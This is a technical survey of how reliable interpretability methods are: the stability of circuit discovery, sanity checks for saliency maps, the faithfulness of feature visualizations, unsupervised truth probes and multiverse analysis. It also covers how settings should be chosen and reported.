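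The conclusions drawn from the circuits are better evidence because Mahale also compared them at a fixed size. Even when the standard sentence named only the early, middle or late layers, 27 percent of equal-size pairs disagreed, compared with 38 percent for random circuits of the same sizes. The discovered circuits therefore provide some information about where the behavior is located, but not enough for an auditor to rely on a single circuit.

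No single setting accounts for the disagreement. Fixing the output measure reduced it most, from 73.2 to 59.4 percent. Fixing the seed, which selects the prompts, reduced it only to 73.1 percent. This is consistent with the resampling results, because fixing the sample can't reduce disagreement much while six other settings vary.

Different edges might still perform the same computation, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found when they varied the inputs for a fixed task. Mahale tested this by recording which prompts each circuit answered correctly. Pairs of circuits matched on 60 percent of prompts, barely more than expected by chance given their accuracies, so Mahale concludes they are not interchangeable. However, accuracy at one end of the range was only 51 percent, about chance for a choice between two names, and circuits that don't perform the task can't show how the model does it. At the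 other end, accuracy was 95 percent and circuits matched on 92 percent of prompts. For those circuits, the test shows mainly that their few errors fall on different prompts.

A coarser result can also be stable when a circuit's edges are not. *CircuitSteer* (2026) builds circuits from SAE features in Gemma-2-2B and averages the features' directions into vectors that steer the model. Circuits built from two random draws of example prompts had an edge overlap of 0.77 for toxic text and 0.58 for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The steering vectors from the two draws had cosine similarities of 0.90 for toxic text and 0.97 for sycophancy, so the vectors were more stable for sycophancy even though its circuit was less stable.

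### A better estimator and the effect of templates

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher traced part of the instability to the formula behind EAP-IG. With points x₀ to x_K on the line from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, EAP-IG computes

(aₑ(x_K) − aₑ(x₀)) · (average of ∇m(xₖ)).

This gives every gradient the same weight, even if the activation hardly moves near some points and jumps near others. Their method, CEAP, weights each gradient by how far the activation moves there:

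Σ ∇m(xₖ) · (aₑ(xₖ₊₁) − aₑ(xₖ)).

An example from their proof shows the difference:

| Part of the path | Change in activation | Gradient | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Middle third | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Last third | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |

The edge's real effect is 0.67, which is also its CEAP score. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 1.67 by the average gradient of 0.67 and gets 1.11, so it ranks this edge above one whose real effect is 1. The proof that CEAP avoids such errors assumes the output is a sum of separate branches, which is a simplification of a real network.

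Wu, Tonin and Cevher tested CEAP and EAP-IG on four models of the GPT-2 and Pythia families, with 200 points each. For each task, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, at similar faithfulness. This is a real improvement, since both methods are meant to measure the same quantity.

Rewording the prompt is a harder problem. When a separate circuit was computed for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group and hardly at all between groups. In one comparison, the circuits for two sentences had 712 and 754 edges, with a Jaccard index of 0.126. For one of these sentences, the full model gave the correct verb form a probability 12 percentage points higher than the wrong form. That lead fell to 7 points with the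 sentence's own circuit, and with the other sentence's circuit the wrong form led by 22 points.

This seems to contradict the overlap of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found under paraphrasing. Both results can hold if a dataset mixes several templates. Averaging then selects the strongest edges from each template's circuit, and the combined circuit can stay stable even though no single prompt uses all of it. Instability on resampled data might then partly reflect a change in the mix of templates.

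Wu, Tonin and Cevher tested 30 agreement templates in GPT-2 small, and these formed only two clear groups, so a few circuits might cover most phrasings of a simple task. They conclude, however, that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can phrase a task in endless ways. That would follow if new templates kept activating new circuits.

They also tested whether models trained to have mostly zero weights, taken from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), use one circuit for all templates. On a task about closing quotation marks in computer code, circuits for different templates overlapped by an average of 0.37 to 0.38 in ordinary models and 0.21 to 0.34 in sparse ones. As the number of nonzero weights fell, this overlap rose, but so did the overlap between circuits for different tasks, which suggests that the sparsest models simply reuse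 more of their parts.

### Circuits with a guarantee

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) build one circuit from many runs. They delete each prompt with probability p, run an existing discovery method on the remaining prompts, and repeat this 1,000 times. An edge enters the certified circuit only if a statistical test shows that more than a fraction τ of such runs would select it.

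The IOI experiment on GPT-2 small used p = 0.95 and τ = 0.90, which guarantees stability against nine added, removed or replaced prompts. A random sample misses all nine edited prompts with probability 0.95⁹, or 0.63, so the edits can affect at most 37 percent of the runs. An edge that was in 90 percent of runs must therefore still be in at least 53 percent. In general, the guarantee covers r edits as long as pʳ is at least 1.5 − τ.

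This guarantee protects the majority vote but not the certified circuit. An edge whose vote share falls from 90 to 53 percent keeps its majority but no longer passes the 90 percent threshold, so rerunning the whole procedure on the edited prompts could produce a smaller circuit. The guarantee also assumes a fixed discovery method and does not cover a change of estimator, replacement value or output measure.

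With EAP-IG as the base method, the certified IOI circuit used 12.9 percent of the model's edges and the ordinary one used 30 percent. Both answered every held-out prompt correctly. For Greater-Than, the certified circuit used 1 percent of edges and the ordinary one 4 percent. These comparisons favor certification somewhat, because Anani and colleagues tried nine combinations of p and τ per task and reported the most accurate, breaking ties by choosing the smaller circuit.

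The largest guarantees, up to 59 edits, used p = 0.99 with only 100 prompts. Each run uses one prompt on average, and 37 percent of samples contain none. The data alone therefore cannot put an edge in more than 63 percent of runs, which is below every threshold tested. These guarantees depend on how the program treats empty samples.

When the procedure was repeated with 40 seeds on an image classifier, the certified circuits had an average overlap of 0.973. This is encouraging but expected, since each circuit already averages over 1,000 random samples.

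### Learning a mask over the edges

Scoring edges one at a time ignores how they interact. If two edges carry the same information, removing either has no effect, but removing both may destroy the behavior. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, instead optimize all edges together. Each edge gets a mask value z between 0 and 1, and passes on

z × (clean activation) + (1 − z) × (corrupted activation).

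Gradient descent adjusts the masks to keep the circuit's output close to the full model's, while a penalty pushes edges out:

λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²,

where s is the current fraction of removed edges and t is a target. The target rises steadily from 0 during the run, and λ₁ and λ₂ also change, by gradient ascent. The objective is therefore different at every step, so the number of steps determines how quickly the pressure to remove edges grows. At the end, a cutoff such as 0.5 turns the masks into a list of edges.

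The learned mask was far more faithful to the full model than EAP. On a version of IOI with 30 templates, with 96.6 percent of edges removed, the divergence from the full model was 0.25 for the learned mask and 3.47 for EAP when both used 200 prompts. With 100,000 prompts, the divergences were 0.20 and 3.78. More data did not help EAP, so its main problem here was its approximation rather than too few prompts. The learned mask also recovered the known circuits of two small transformers built from written programs.

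Bhaskar and colleagues report that sparsity and faithfulness were "remarkably consistent" across random starting masks. However, when two edges are interchangeable, the starting mask or the random noise in the masks can determine which one stays in the circuit, and both possible circuits score equally well.

They also applied the method to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.9 million edges. For logic puzzles such as "(not False) and True", they found one circuit of 1,041 edges when the prompt gave instructions and another of 1,464 when it gave worked examples. The circuits shared 653 edges, 63 percent of the smaller one. Their Jaccard index was 0.35, and the maximum for circuits of these sizes is 0.71. They infer that the model uses largely the same mechanism in both cases, and an overlap 1,700 times the chance level supports this. The differences are harder to interpret without two runs on the same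 type of prompt, which would show how many of the unshared edges come from the search.

Later work added more settings. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) searches for the cutoff that removes about 98 percent of edges. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* learns masks over nodes, and its settings include the average and typical size of the random starting values. An automated search tried 256 combinations of settings, in 32 rounds of eight. At every level of performance, the learned circuits were much smaller than those chosen by attribution scores. A search like this also produces many circuits that score almost as well as the best one. Comparing their nodes would show, without further training, whether equally small circuits contain the same nodes.

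## Does agreement between runs show that an explanation is right?

An edge detector is a program that marks where an image's brightness changes sharply. It gives the same result on every run, and the result can look like a good heatmap, because a bird classifier may well rely on the bird's outline. But the program never uses the classifier, so its output can't explain the classifier's decision.

If an explanation is a single number, such as one pixel's score, its expected squared error is

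(average over runs − correct value)² + variance between runs.

Repeating a method with new seeds measures only the variance of its output. The edge detector's output has zero variance, but its average can be arbitrarily far from the correct value.

### Heatmaps that hardly depend on the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether heatmap methods behave like edge detectors. They replaced the weights of Inception v3 with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output down to the input, and compared each new heatmap with the original. Full randomization erases everything the network learned, so a heatmap that stays the same afterward can't depend on that learning.

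The plain gradient changed a lot, as did Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation hardly changed. It computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero wherever the signal passes back through a ReLU, which produces clean, attractive pictures. The method uses no random seed, so repeated runs always agree.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until they gave the shuffled label for more than 95 percent of the training images. The networks could only memorize these labels, so they did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit, as if the digit's shape had determined the answer.

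For Integrated Gradients, the verdict depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the scores. With a black baseline, the method multiplies each pixel's value by an average gradient, so the image itself shapes the map:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Average gradient, trained network | 2 | −3 | 1 |
| Average gradient, random network | −1 | 1 | −2 |
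| Score, trained network | 0 | −3 | 10 |
| Score, random network | 0 | 1 | −20 |

The Spearman correlation between the two networks' maps is 1 for absolute values, because the pixels rank in the same order, but −1 when signs are kept. On Inception v3, the correlation with signs fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, while the bird's outline stayed visible for several more stages. Someone who looks only at where a map is bright could miss that the network no longer works.

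### Replies to the randomization test

Later researchers accepted that an explanation should depend on the network but questioned what the test shows about particular methods. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that when a digit is the only object in an image, the trained network's map should highlight it, and a random network's map may highlight it too. They therefore built tasks for which they knew the correct map. In one task, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the added shape. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second.

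The method can therefore depend on what a network has learned. But this doesn't help someone who has only an ordinary photograph and gets nearly the same map from a trained and an untrained network. Yona and Greenfeld also judged their maps by eye.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from two tests that gave conflicting results for Guided Backpropagation. The method did badly when they randomized the network, but it beat the plain gradient when they blurred the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 photographs and measured how far the network's confidence fell. They found two reasons to distrust rankings from the randomization test.

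One is that the test rewards noise. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance near zero, so their SSIM is also near zero, which counts as an excellent result. A noise generator would pass the randomization test and fail a comparison between seeds, while an edge detector would do the reverse. Neither check can replace the other.

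The other reason is that randomizing only the top layers leaves much of the computation in place. A theorem by Binder and colleagues implies that if the activations in one group are at least ten times as large as those in another group with the same number of units, a random unit in the next layer has at most about a 3 percent chance of getting a larger positive contribution from the weaker group. Regions with strong activations therefore still dominate, and an accurate map should still show them. In ResNet-34, some connections skip layers, and the class scores remained clearly correlated with the original ones after a layer was randomized.

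This second argument doesn't explain why a map would survive randomizing every layer, as Guided Backpropagation's did. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes that methods that change the rules for passing gradients back tend to produce maps that line up with the input image, even when the weights are random. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) fits this explanation, since every method it tested that doesn't change those rules was sensitive to random weights.

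In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) reduced the effect of noise by averaging each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing maps. The gradient-based methods then looked worse, as Binder and colleagues would predict. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 for VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 for ResNet-18, so this noise explains about a tenth of the gap. They also tried a version of the test that measures how much more complex a map becomes after full randomization. No method was consistently best across their networks and datasets.

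Different similarity measures can lead to opposite conclusions. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compared maps for 28 images before and after full randomization. The table includes the built-in heatmaps of the paper's own classifier and those from RISE, which hides random parts of the image. For unrelated maps, the expected overlap of the top 10 percent of scores is about 0.10.

| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 10% |
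|---|---|---|---|
| qZACH-ViT's own maps | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |

The first two methods appear to ignore the network when their maps are compared by cosine similarity, but their pixel rankings changed almost completely. The two measures disagree because the maps are smooth, so all their scores are similar. For example, the maps (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 but rank the pixels in opposite orders.

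Researchers still use the test, and it catches methods that barely respond to the weights. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), SplitLRP's maps before and after randomization had a rank correlation of about 1.00 in some configurations. *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits SSIM because of the criticism by Binder and colleagues, and adds that sensitivity to the weights does not imply faithfulness. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test to check whether a map responds to the weights at all, but not to rank the methods that do.

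### Smoother maps and different networks

Averaging over more noisy copies makes SmoothGrad's runs agree better, but it also makes the maps of different networks more alike. Bansal and colleagues compared SmoothGrad maps of an ordinary ResNet-50, made with up to 800 copies, with plain gradient maps of the adversarially trained version. The average SSIM rose to as much as 1.4 times its value without smoothing. Guided Backpropagation raised the average similarity more, from 0.239 to 0.377.

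They warn that such smoothing could mislead users, but part of the increase in similarity may be correct. Both networks classified every image correctly, so they may rely on some of the same outlines, which noise hides in the ordinary network's gradient. The two networks also remained easy to tell apart, since a 1.4-fold increase from 0.239 gives about 0.33, far below the 0.79 between SmoothGrad maps of the ordinary network with different numbers of copies. Still, high similarity between runs is little evidence that an explanation is right until it has been compared with the similarity between networks.

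### Pictures that a network processes differently

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, devised a similar check for activation maximization. If a synthesized picture for the class "cat" shows how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats, in the earlier layers as well as at the output. They made pictures for the output units of Inception-V1 with Olah and colleagues' method, and measured the Spearman correlation between the activations for different images in each layer. They then rescaled the result to

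(s_picture − s_different) / (s_same − s_different),

where s_picture compares a class's picture with its photographs, s_same compares photographs of the same class, and s_different compares photographs of different classes. A value of 1 means that the picture resembles cat photographs as much as they resemble one another. A value of 0 means that it resembles them no more than an airplane does.

The values were close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Some difference in the early layers is harmless, because a picture can have unusual colors and textures and still show the right object. But the low values extended into layers that researchers describe as detecting parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the pictures do not explain how the network processes natural images.

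The evidence is strong for this method and network, but it covers only output units. Hidden units have no class labels, so testing them would require another way to choose the photographs. The check would also be less informative for VITAL, which should score well partly because it adjusts its pictures to match the activations of real photographs. Geirhos and colleagues regard the check as necessary but not sufficient. They also showed that someone who can modify a network can make its visualizations misleading while barely changing how it handles photographs.

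Geirhos and colleagues analyzed an ideal case in which every run finds the inputs that produce a unit's highest and lowest possible activations. A user can then predict the unit's activation f(x) for a new image by guessing the midpoint between these two values, which is never wrong by more than half the range. They proved that no other rule can guarantee a smaller error if the user knows nothing else about f except that it is a neural network.

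Two units can have identical visualizations but respond very differently to other inputs. Suppose an image has a single pixel with a value between 0 and 1. One unit could stay near 0 until the pixel reaches 0.99 and then jump to 1. Another could jump to nearly 1 at 0.01 and then rise very slowly. Both have their lowest activation at 0 and their highest at 1, so their visualizations are the same, but at 0.5 one is almost inactive and the other almost fully active. Even knowing that the function is convex doesn't remove the problem. Of the function types examined, only constant functions and linear functions of a single input allow exact predictions of a unit's activation.

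These are worst-case results, and trained units may be much more regular than the worst case. MACO's pictures, for example, helped people in Fel and colleagues' prediction test. But the theorems rule out a guarantee that an explanation is right, even when runs agree perfectly. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the pictures to form hypotheses and testing them by other means.

### Probes that agree on the wrong property

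Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is meant to find a direction that represents truth. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy its loss equally well. Let h be 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the others. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has the loss

(h + (1 − h) − 1)² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0,

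which is the lowest possible. The theorem does not guarantee that a linear probe can represent every such property, so they also tested what probes learn in practice.

The experiments used movie reviews and the language model Chinchilla-70B, with 50 seeds for each kind of probe. One experiment added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The first principal component then separated the prompts by the added word, and its accuracy on whether a review was positive fell to 50 percent, or chance. CCS also fell to chance on the reviews, but its results differed between seeds. Many probes identified the added word perfectly, and others did not.

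In a more realistic experiment, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The CCS probes no longer split into two groups, and they predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A careful user would have seen from the disagreement over "Banana" and "Shed" that something was wrong, but would have found the agreement over Alice's opinion reassuring, even though the probes had still learned the wrong property.

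In *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues partly fixed the problem. They averaged the two activations for each question, clustered these averages, and normalized the activations within each cluster. This removes much of the difference between "Banana" and "Shed" prompts before training. On Mistral-7B, CCS's accuracy rose from 0.53 to 0.77 and the principal component's from 0.51 to 0.81, compared with 0.94 for a probe trained with labels. The method doesn't distinguish what a model knows from what it represents a character as believing, which is the harder problem in the Alice experiment.

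### Plausible explanations of random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose signals seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. It had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5 percent threshold, testing 1,000 unrelated signals produces about 50 false discoveries.

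*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a multiple-testing problem and a deeper one that statistical correction doesn't fix. The paper gave 300 sentences from movie reviews to BERT with random weights. Before correction for multiple tests, some directions in its activations correlated significantly with whether the review was positive, and a linear probe predicted this better than chance. Correction would probably remove the correlations but not the probe's success. Retraining the probe with more seeds wouldn't remove it either, because a random network with fixed weights gives the same activations every time, and a well-trained linear probe reaches the same accuracy on them.

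The paper's remedy is to apply the whole method to many randomized networks and ask how often they do as well as the trained one. If B random networks are tested, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048. The paper used 100 in each of three experiments:

| Property | Model | Compared with guessing | Compared with randomized networks |
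|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review | BERT | every layer is better | no layer is significantly better |
| Part of speech | BERT | every layer is better | only the middle layers are significantly better |
| Location of a named place | Pythia-160M | every layer is better | the last layers are significantly better |

A random network can do well because the words already contain much of the answer. In the test on places, the researchers kept Pythia's trained word vectors and randomized only the layers above them. The word vectors alone explained about 45 percent of the variation in location, and a probe could still recover 38 percent after all the random layers. A probe's success on a trained network is therefore weak evidence that the network's layers computed the property.

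The sentiment result leaves open whether BERT computes anything about sentiment. Each probe had only 1,000 sentences, and the trained network's advantage, though not significant, grew in later layers. Comparing BERT with a fully randomized network tests whether training mattered at all, while comparing it with one that keeps the trained word vectors tests whether the later layers added anything.

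### When disagreement is informative

Some disagreements between runs accurately reflect the network. Runs that show different scenes for the "movie theater" unit describe it better than runs that all show rows of seats. SAEs with different features can also describe the same subspace equally well.

Redundant mechanisms have a similar effect on circuits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A model copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. A circuit keeps some components and fixes the others at 0.

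| | Output for X = 0 | Output for X = 1 | Output for X = 0 with A set to 1 | Output for X = 0 with B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits match the model on ordinary inputs. A search for the smallest one could return A with one seed and B with another, giving a Jaccard index of 0 between the two results. Both runs would still be informative, because each would have found a component that is sufficient by itself. If the seed selected A or B with equal probability, five runs would all agree only 6 percent of the time, so repeated runs would soon reveal the redundancy. A program that always broke ties in favor of A would return the same result every time and hide the redundancy. An engineer who then disabled A to remove the behavior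 would fail, because B would still produce it.

The last two columns resolve the ambiguity, because only the circuit with both components predicts what happens when someone sets A or B directly. The interventions to try are obvious in this small model. But in a large network, a backup component may matter only for certain inputs, and finding the interventions that expose it is an unsolved problem.

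Two runs can disagree because a search was unfinished or used too few prompts, so disagreement alone is not evidence that the model has redundant components. A researcher can check for redundancy by disabling the components each run found, first separately and then together. If the behavior persists when either set is disabled but not when both are, the two runs probably found real alternatives.

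### What repeated runs can establish

If runs from varied starting points agree, their result is probably not an accident of the solver. For example, if an alternative appears in 10 percent of runs, thirty independent runs have only a 4 percent chance of missing it. This conclusion covers only the settings that varied, so agreement across thirty seeds at one blur radius is not evidence about the result at another radius.

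*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes variation between runs from three other failures. The best available explanation may fit the network poorly, several incompatible explanations may fit equally well, or the study may measure something other than what it makes claims about. Repeated runs sometimes reveal competing explanations, as with A and B, but they can't show that no others exist.

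Different evidence addresses these failures. Take the claim that a hidden unit detects cars and that the network uses it to recognize them:

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Did one search happen to produce the car picture? | repeated runs from varied starts |
| Can the method recover a correct answer? | the same method on a unit that researchers built to detect a chosen object |
| Does the result depend on training? | the same method on networks with random weights |
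| Does the unit respond to cars in photographs? | photographs with the car removed and everything else unchanged |
| Does the network use the unit? | changes in the network's answers when someone alters the unit's activation |

None of this evidence is perfect. A method that recovers the answer in a constructed network may fail in a real one, as the five-step encoder for SAEs did after succeeding on synthetic data. Setting an activation to zero can push a network into a state that never occurs naturally, and a backup component can hide the effect. But these tests can contradict a claim even when every run agrees on it. If removing the cars from photographs leaves the unit's activation unchanged, the unit isn't detecting them, even if a hundred runs produced matching pictures of cars.

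## How should settings be chosen and reported?

To train an image classifier, one can try several learning rates and keep the one that gives the fewest errors on held-out images. Explanations have no such score, because nobody knows the correct heatmap or the complete list of features for a real network. Users therefore keep a method's default settings, pick the result that looks clearest, or optimize a stand-in for correctness such as the deletion test. Training-data attribution is a partial exception, because retraining shows what deleting examples does. Wang, Deng and colleagues proposed a rule for choosing the damping without retraining, and they could check that rule against retraining results.

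Software such as *o-MEGA* (2025) can automate the choice by searching over explanation methods and their settings for the best evaluation scores. In one configuration file, LIME can use 80 or 90 samples and a kernel width of 450 or 750. The search can only find the best of these listed options. Going from 80 samples to 90 reduces the random error by only about 6 percent, so the random seed could easily determine which of the two scores higher.

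### Evaluation metrics have settings too

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, showed how much a proxy score depends on its own settings. They compared three attribution methods: the plain gradient, KernelSHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). KernelSHAP hides parts of the input and fits a linear model, much as LIME does. LRP divides the output score among the units of each layer, working back to the pixels. They scored the methods with a version of the deletion test that removes pixels in groups and measures the area under the confidence curve, so a lower score is better.

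The user must choose the size of the groups, what replaces the removed pixels, and whether to rescale the attribution scores first. Wickstrøm and colleagues took three group sizes, three replacements and two rescaling options from common practice, which makes 18 combinations. On handwritten digits, switching the replacement from random noise to a blur changed the ranking:

| Method | Score with noise | Score with blur |
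|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |

Changing the settings moved LRP from last place to first. On chest X-rays, each of the three methods ranked first under some of the settings Wickstrøm and colleagues tried. A researcher could therefore choose settings that favor a new method and cite a precedent for each setting.

Some changes in score don't matter. In one comparison on digits, all three scores fell by about half but kept the same order. This is expected when the group size doubles, because the curve then has half as many steps. On ImageNet, the plain gradient came first in every reported comparison, although some settings nearly eliminated its lead.

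One proposed remedy is to rank the methods under all 18 combinations of settings and average the ranks. Across four datasets, the average rank was 0.29 for LRP, 0.31 for KernelSHAP and 0.41 for the plain gradient, where 0 is best. The standard deviations, 0.14 to 0.31, are too large to separate LRP from KernelSHAP. Averaging makes it harder to favor a method by picking one convenient setting, but the user still decides which settings and rival methods to include. It also can't correct a flaw that all 18 combinations share, such as testing the network on unnatural images.

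### Searching for a wanted explanation

In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) studied a more deliberate kind of selection, in which an analyst searches many accurate models for one with a convenient explanation. The name comes from p-hacking, which means trying many statistical analyses and reporting only a significant one. The researchers measured feature importance with SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the input features. For each of 23 tabular datasets, they trained a standard model and noted its most important feature. They then looked for a model that was at least as accurate but for which that feature was not among the top three.

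An automated search that optimized accuracy and the explanation together found such a model within an hour for 15 of the 23 datasets, and in under six minutes for 14 of those. On a heart disease dataset, some models that were more accurate than the standard one reversed the apparent effect of a patient's height. The search works best when features contain overlapping information, because a model can then use one instead of another without losing accuracy. In a separate 12-hour search, every attempt failed for 20 of 92 features.

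Sharma and colleagues present no evidence that anyone has done this in practice. Their conflicting explanations also describe different models, so each may be accurate for its own. If an analyst varies only the explanation method's settings, any conflicting explanations describe the same network. The search is also usually much faster, because the analyst doesn't need to train new models.

They suggest that a reviewer detect such selection by running many reasonable analyses and plotting a histogram of the results. A published explanation far out in the tail deserves scrutiny. They also recommend preregistration, which means publishing the analysis plan before seeing any results. Mahale preregistered the circuit experiments, fixing the decision thresholds and drafting an abstract for each of the two possible outcomes before the main run.

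### Multiverse analysis

Multiverse analysis uses the same kind of search but reports every result. As Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, the researcher lists the decisions in an analysis, finds reasonable alternatives for each, removes combinations that make no sense, and runs all the rest. The researcher then reports how many combinations support the conclusion.

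In one example, Linde and colleagues reran a study of friendships in school classes with 324 combinations of settings. The original study had concluded that helpful children are more likely to have friends and that similarly helpful children are more likely to be friends with each other. The first conclusion held in all but five combinations, but the second held in only 47. In the other 277, the 95 percent confidence interval included zero.

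The figure of 47 depends heavily on how the analysis measured similarity. The conclusion held in 41 of the 162 combinations that used the absolute difference between two children's scores, but in only 6 of the 162 that used the squared difference. Many of the models also failed to converge. Depending on the settings, only 3 to 12 of the 34 classes gave usable results, and fewer classes meant wider intervals. Some of the other 277 combinations therefore had too little data to support any conclusion, which is not evidence against the hypothesis.

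Failed runs also affected Mahale's multiverse of circuits. The most common statement about where the behavior is located accounted for 41.1 percent of the configurations that produced a circuit. Mahale proposes filing such a statement only if its share reaches a threshold fixed in advance, and the lowest threshold tested was 80 percent. However, the rule for choosing a circuit's size rejected 0.3 percent of configurations with one output measure and 77.9 percent with another. As a result, one measure supplied 52 percent of the circuits, although the plan gave each of the four measures 25 percent. Readers can notice such an imbalance only if the researcher reports failures separately for each setting.

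AI agents have made these analyses much cheaper. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), agents reanalyzed ten published management studies using 1,755 combinations of analysis choices, for $28 to $96 per study. The share of combinations that preserved a main result's direction and statistical significance ranged from 0 to 78 percent. One agent listed the possible choices and another judged their validity before any results existed, so neither could reject a choice because of its result. But agents can overlook choices that people would make. In a pilot study, all 150 agents fitted a trend line to financial data, while 58 percent of human teams had used a different approach.

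### Poor configurations and different questions

Critics object that counting every combination equally overstates the uncertainty when many of them are poor. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (Okubo, 2026) reviews a recent dispute over a political science study that had computed 3.6 billion estimates. When the sociologist Katrin Auspurg applied stricter rules to one part of the study, only 1,152 of 92,160 combinations qualified. The original researchers replied that researchers disagree about which combinations are justified. Counting combinations can also understate the uncertainty, because a million nearly identical analyses would make any result look robust, as Linde and colleagues point out. The share of combinations that support a conclusion depends on which ones the researcher chose to include, so it is not the probability that the conclusion is true.

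Okubo's main proposal is to group the combinations by the assumptions behind them. One application asks how much union membership raises wages. Over all combinations, the average estimate was only 1.05 times its total standard error, when the usual standard for robustness is 2, and a fifth of the estimates were negative. But researchers disagree about whether occupation influences union membership or the reverse, and the answer determines whether an analysis should adjust for occupation. Okubo set out seven possible causal structures. Six allowed an estimate by adjustment, and each of these gave a positive, statistically significant effect. The pooled result had made a disagreement about causes look like a fragile finding. (The seventh structure allowed no valid estimate from these data.)

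The settings of interpretability methods can be grouped naturally into solver settings and objective settings. Researchers can vary the solver settings for one fixed objective, exclude the runs that did not converge, and count how many of the rest support the conclusion. They should then repeat this for each objective and report the counts separately. For example, a single count for learned masks with two different blur radii would mix answers to different questions.

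Researchers must choose the convergence test in advance, and it must not depend on whether the result looks right. For methods that never converge, such as FAME, they should count the results for each number of steps separately.

### A plan for one unit

Suppose optimization produces an image of a wheel for a hidden unit in an image classifier, and a researcher wants to know whether the wheel depends on the solver settings. The researcher keeps the target, penalties and random transformations fixed and varies the seed (five values), step size (three), step count (three) and optimizer (Adam or plain gradient ascent), for a total of 5 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 90 runs. Each optimizer needs its own three step sizes, because the same step size produces updates of different magnitudes in Adam and plain gradient ascent.

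Varying one setting at a time would take only ten runs: one reference run, plus runs with four other seeds, two other step sizes, two other step counts and one other optimizer. But it would miss interactions, where the effect of one setting depends on another.

To check convergence, the researcher continues every search for as many steps again and keeps a run only if its activation and image barely change. Suppose the ten runs that combine the smallest step size with the fewest steps fail. Someone who doesn't know the settings then labels the other 80 pictures, with these invented results:

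| Optimizer | Seeds 1 to 3 | Seeds 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 24 wheels | 16 wheels |
| Gradient ascent | 24 wheels | 16 clock faces |

The full plan gives 64 wheels and 16 clock faces. If the reference run used Adam with seed 1 and the middle step size and step count, all ten runs of the shortcut would show wheels, because its only gradient ascent run would use seed 1 and its runs with seeds 4 and 5 would use Adam. The shortcut would also miss the convergence failures, because it never combines the smallest step size with the fewest steps.

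*Pinpointing Pivot Points* (Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues, 2026) presents DECIDE, a method for finding which setting is responsible for differences in results. It compares runs that are identical except for one setting, measures how much their results differ, and summarizes these differences over all combinations of the other settings. Here, 40 pairs of converged runs differ only in the optimizer, and in 16 of them (40 percent) the two runs show different objects. Changing only the step size or step count never changes the object. All 16 disagreements involve seeds 4 and 5, so the optimizer affects the object only for some starting points.

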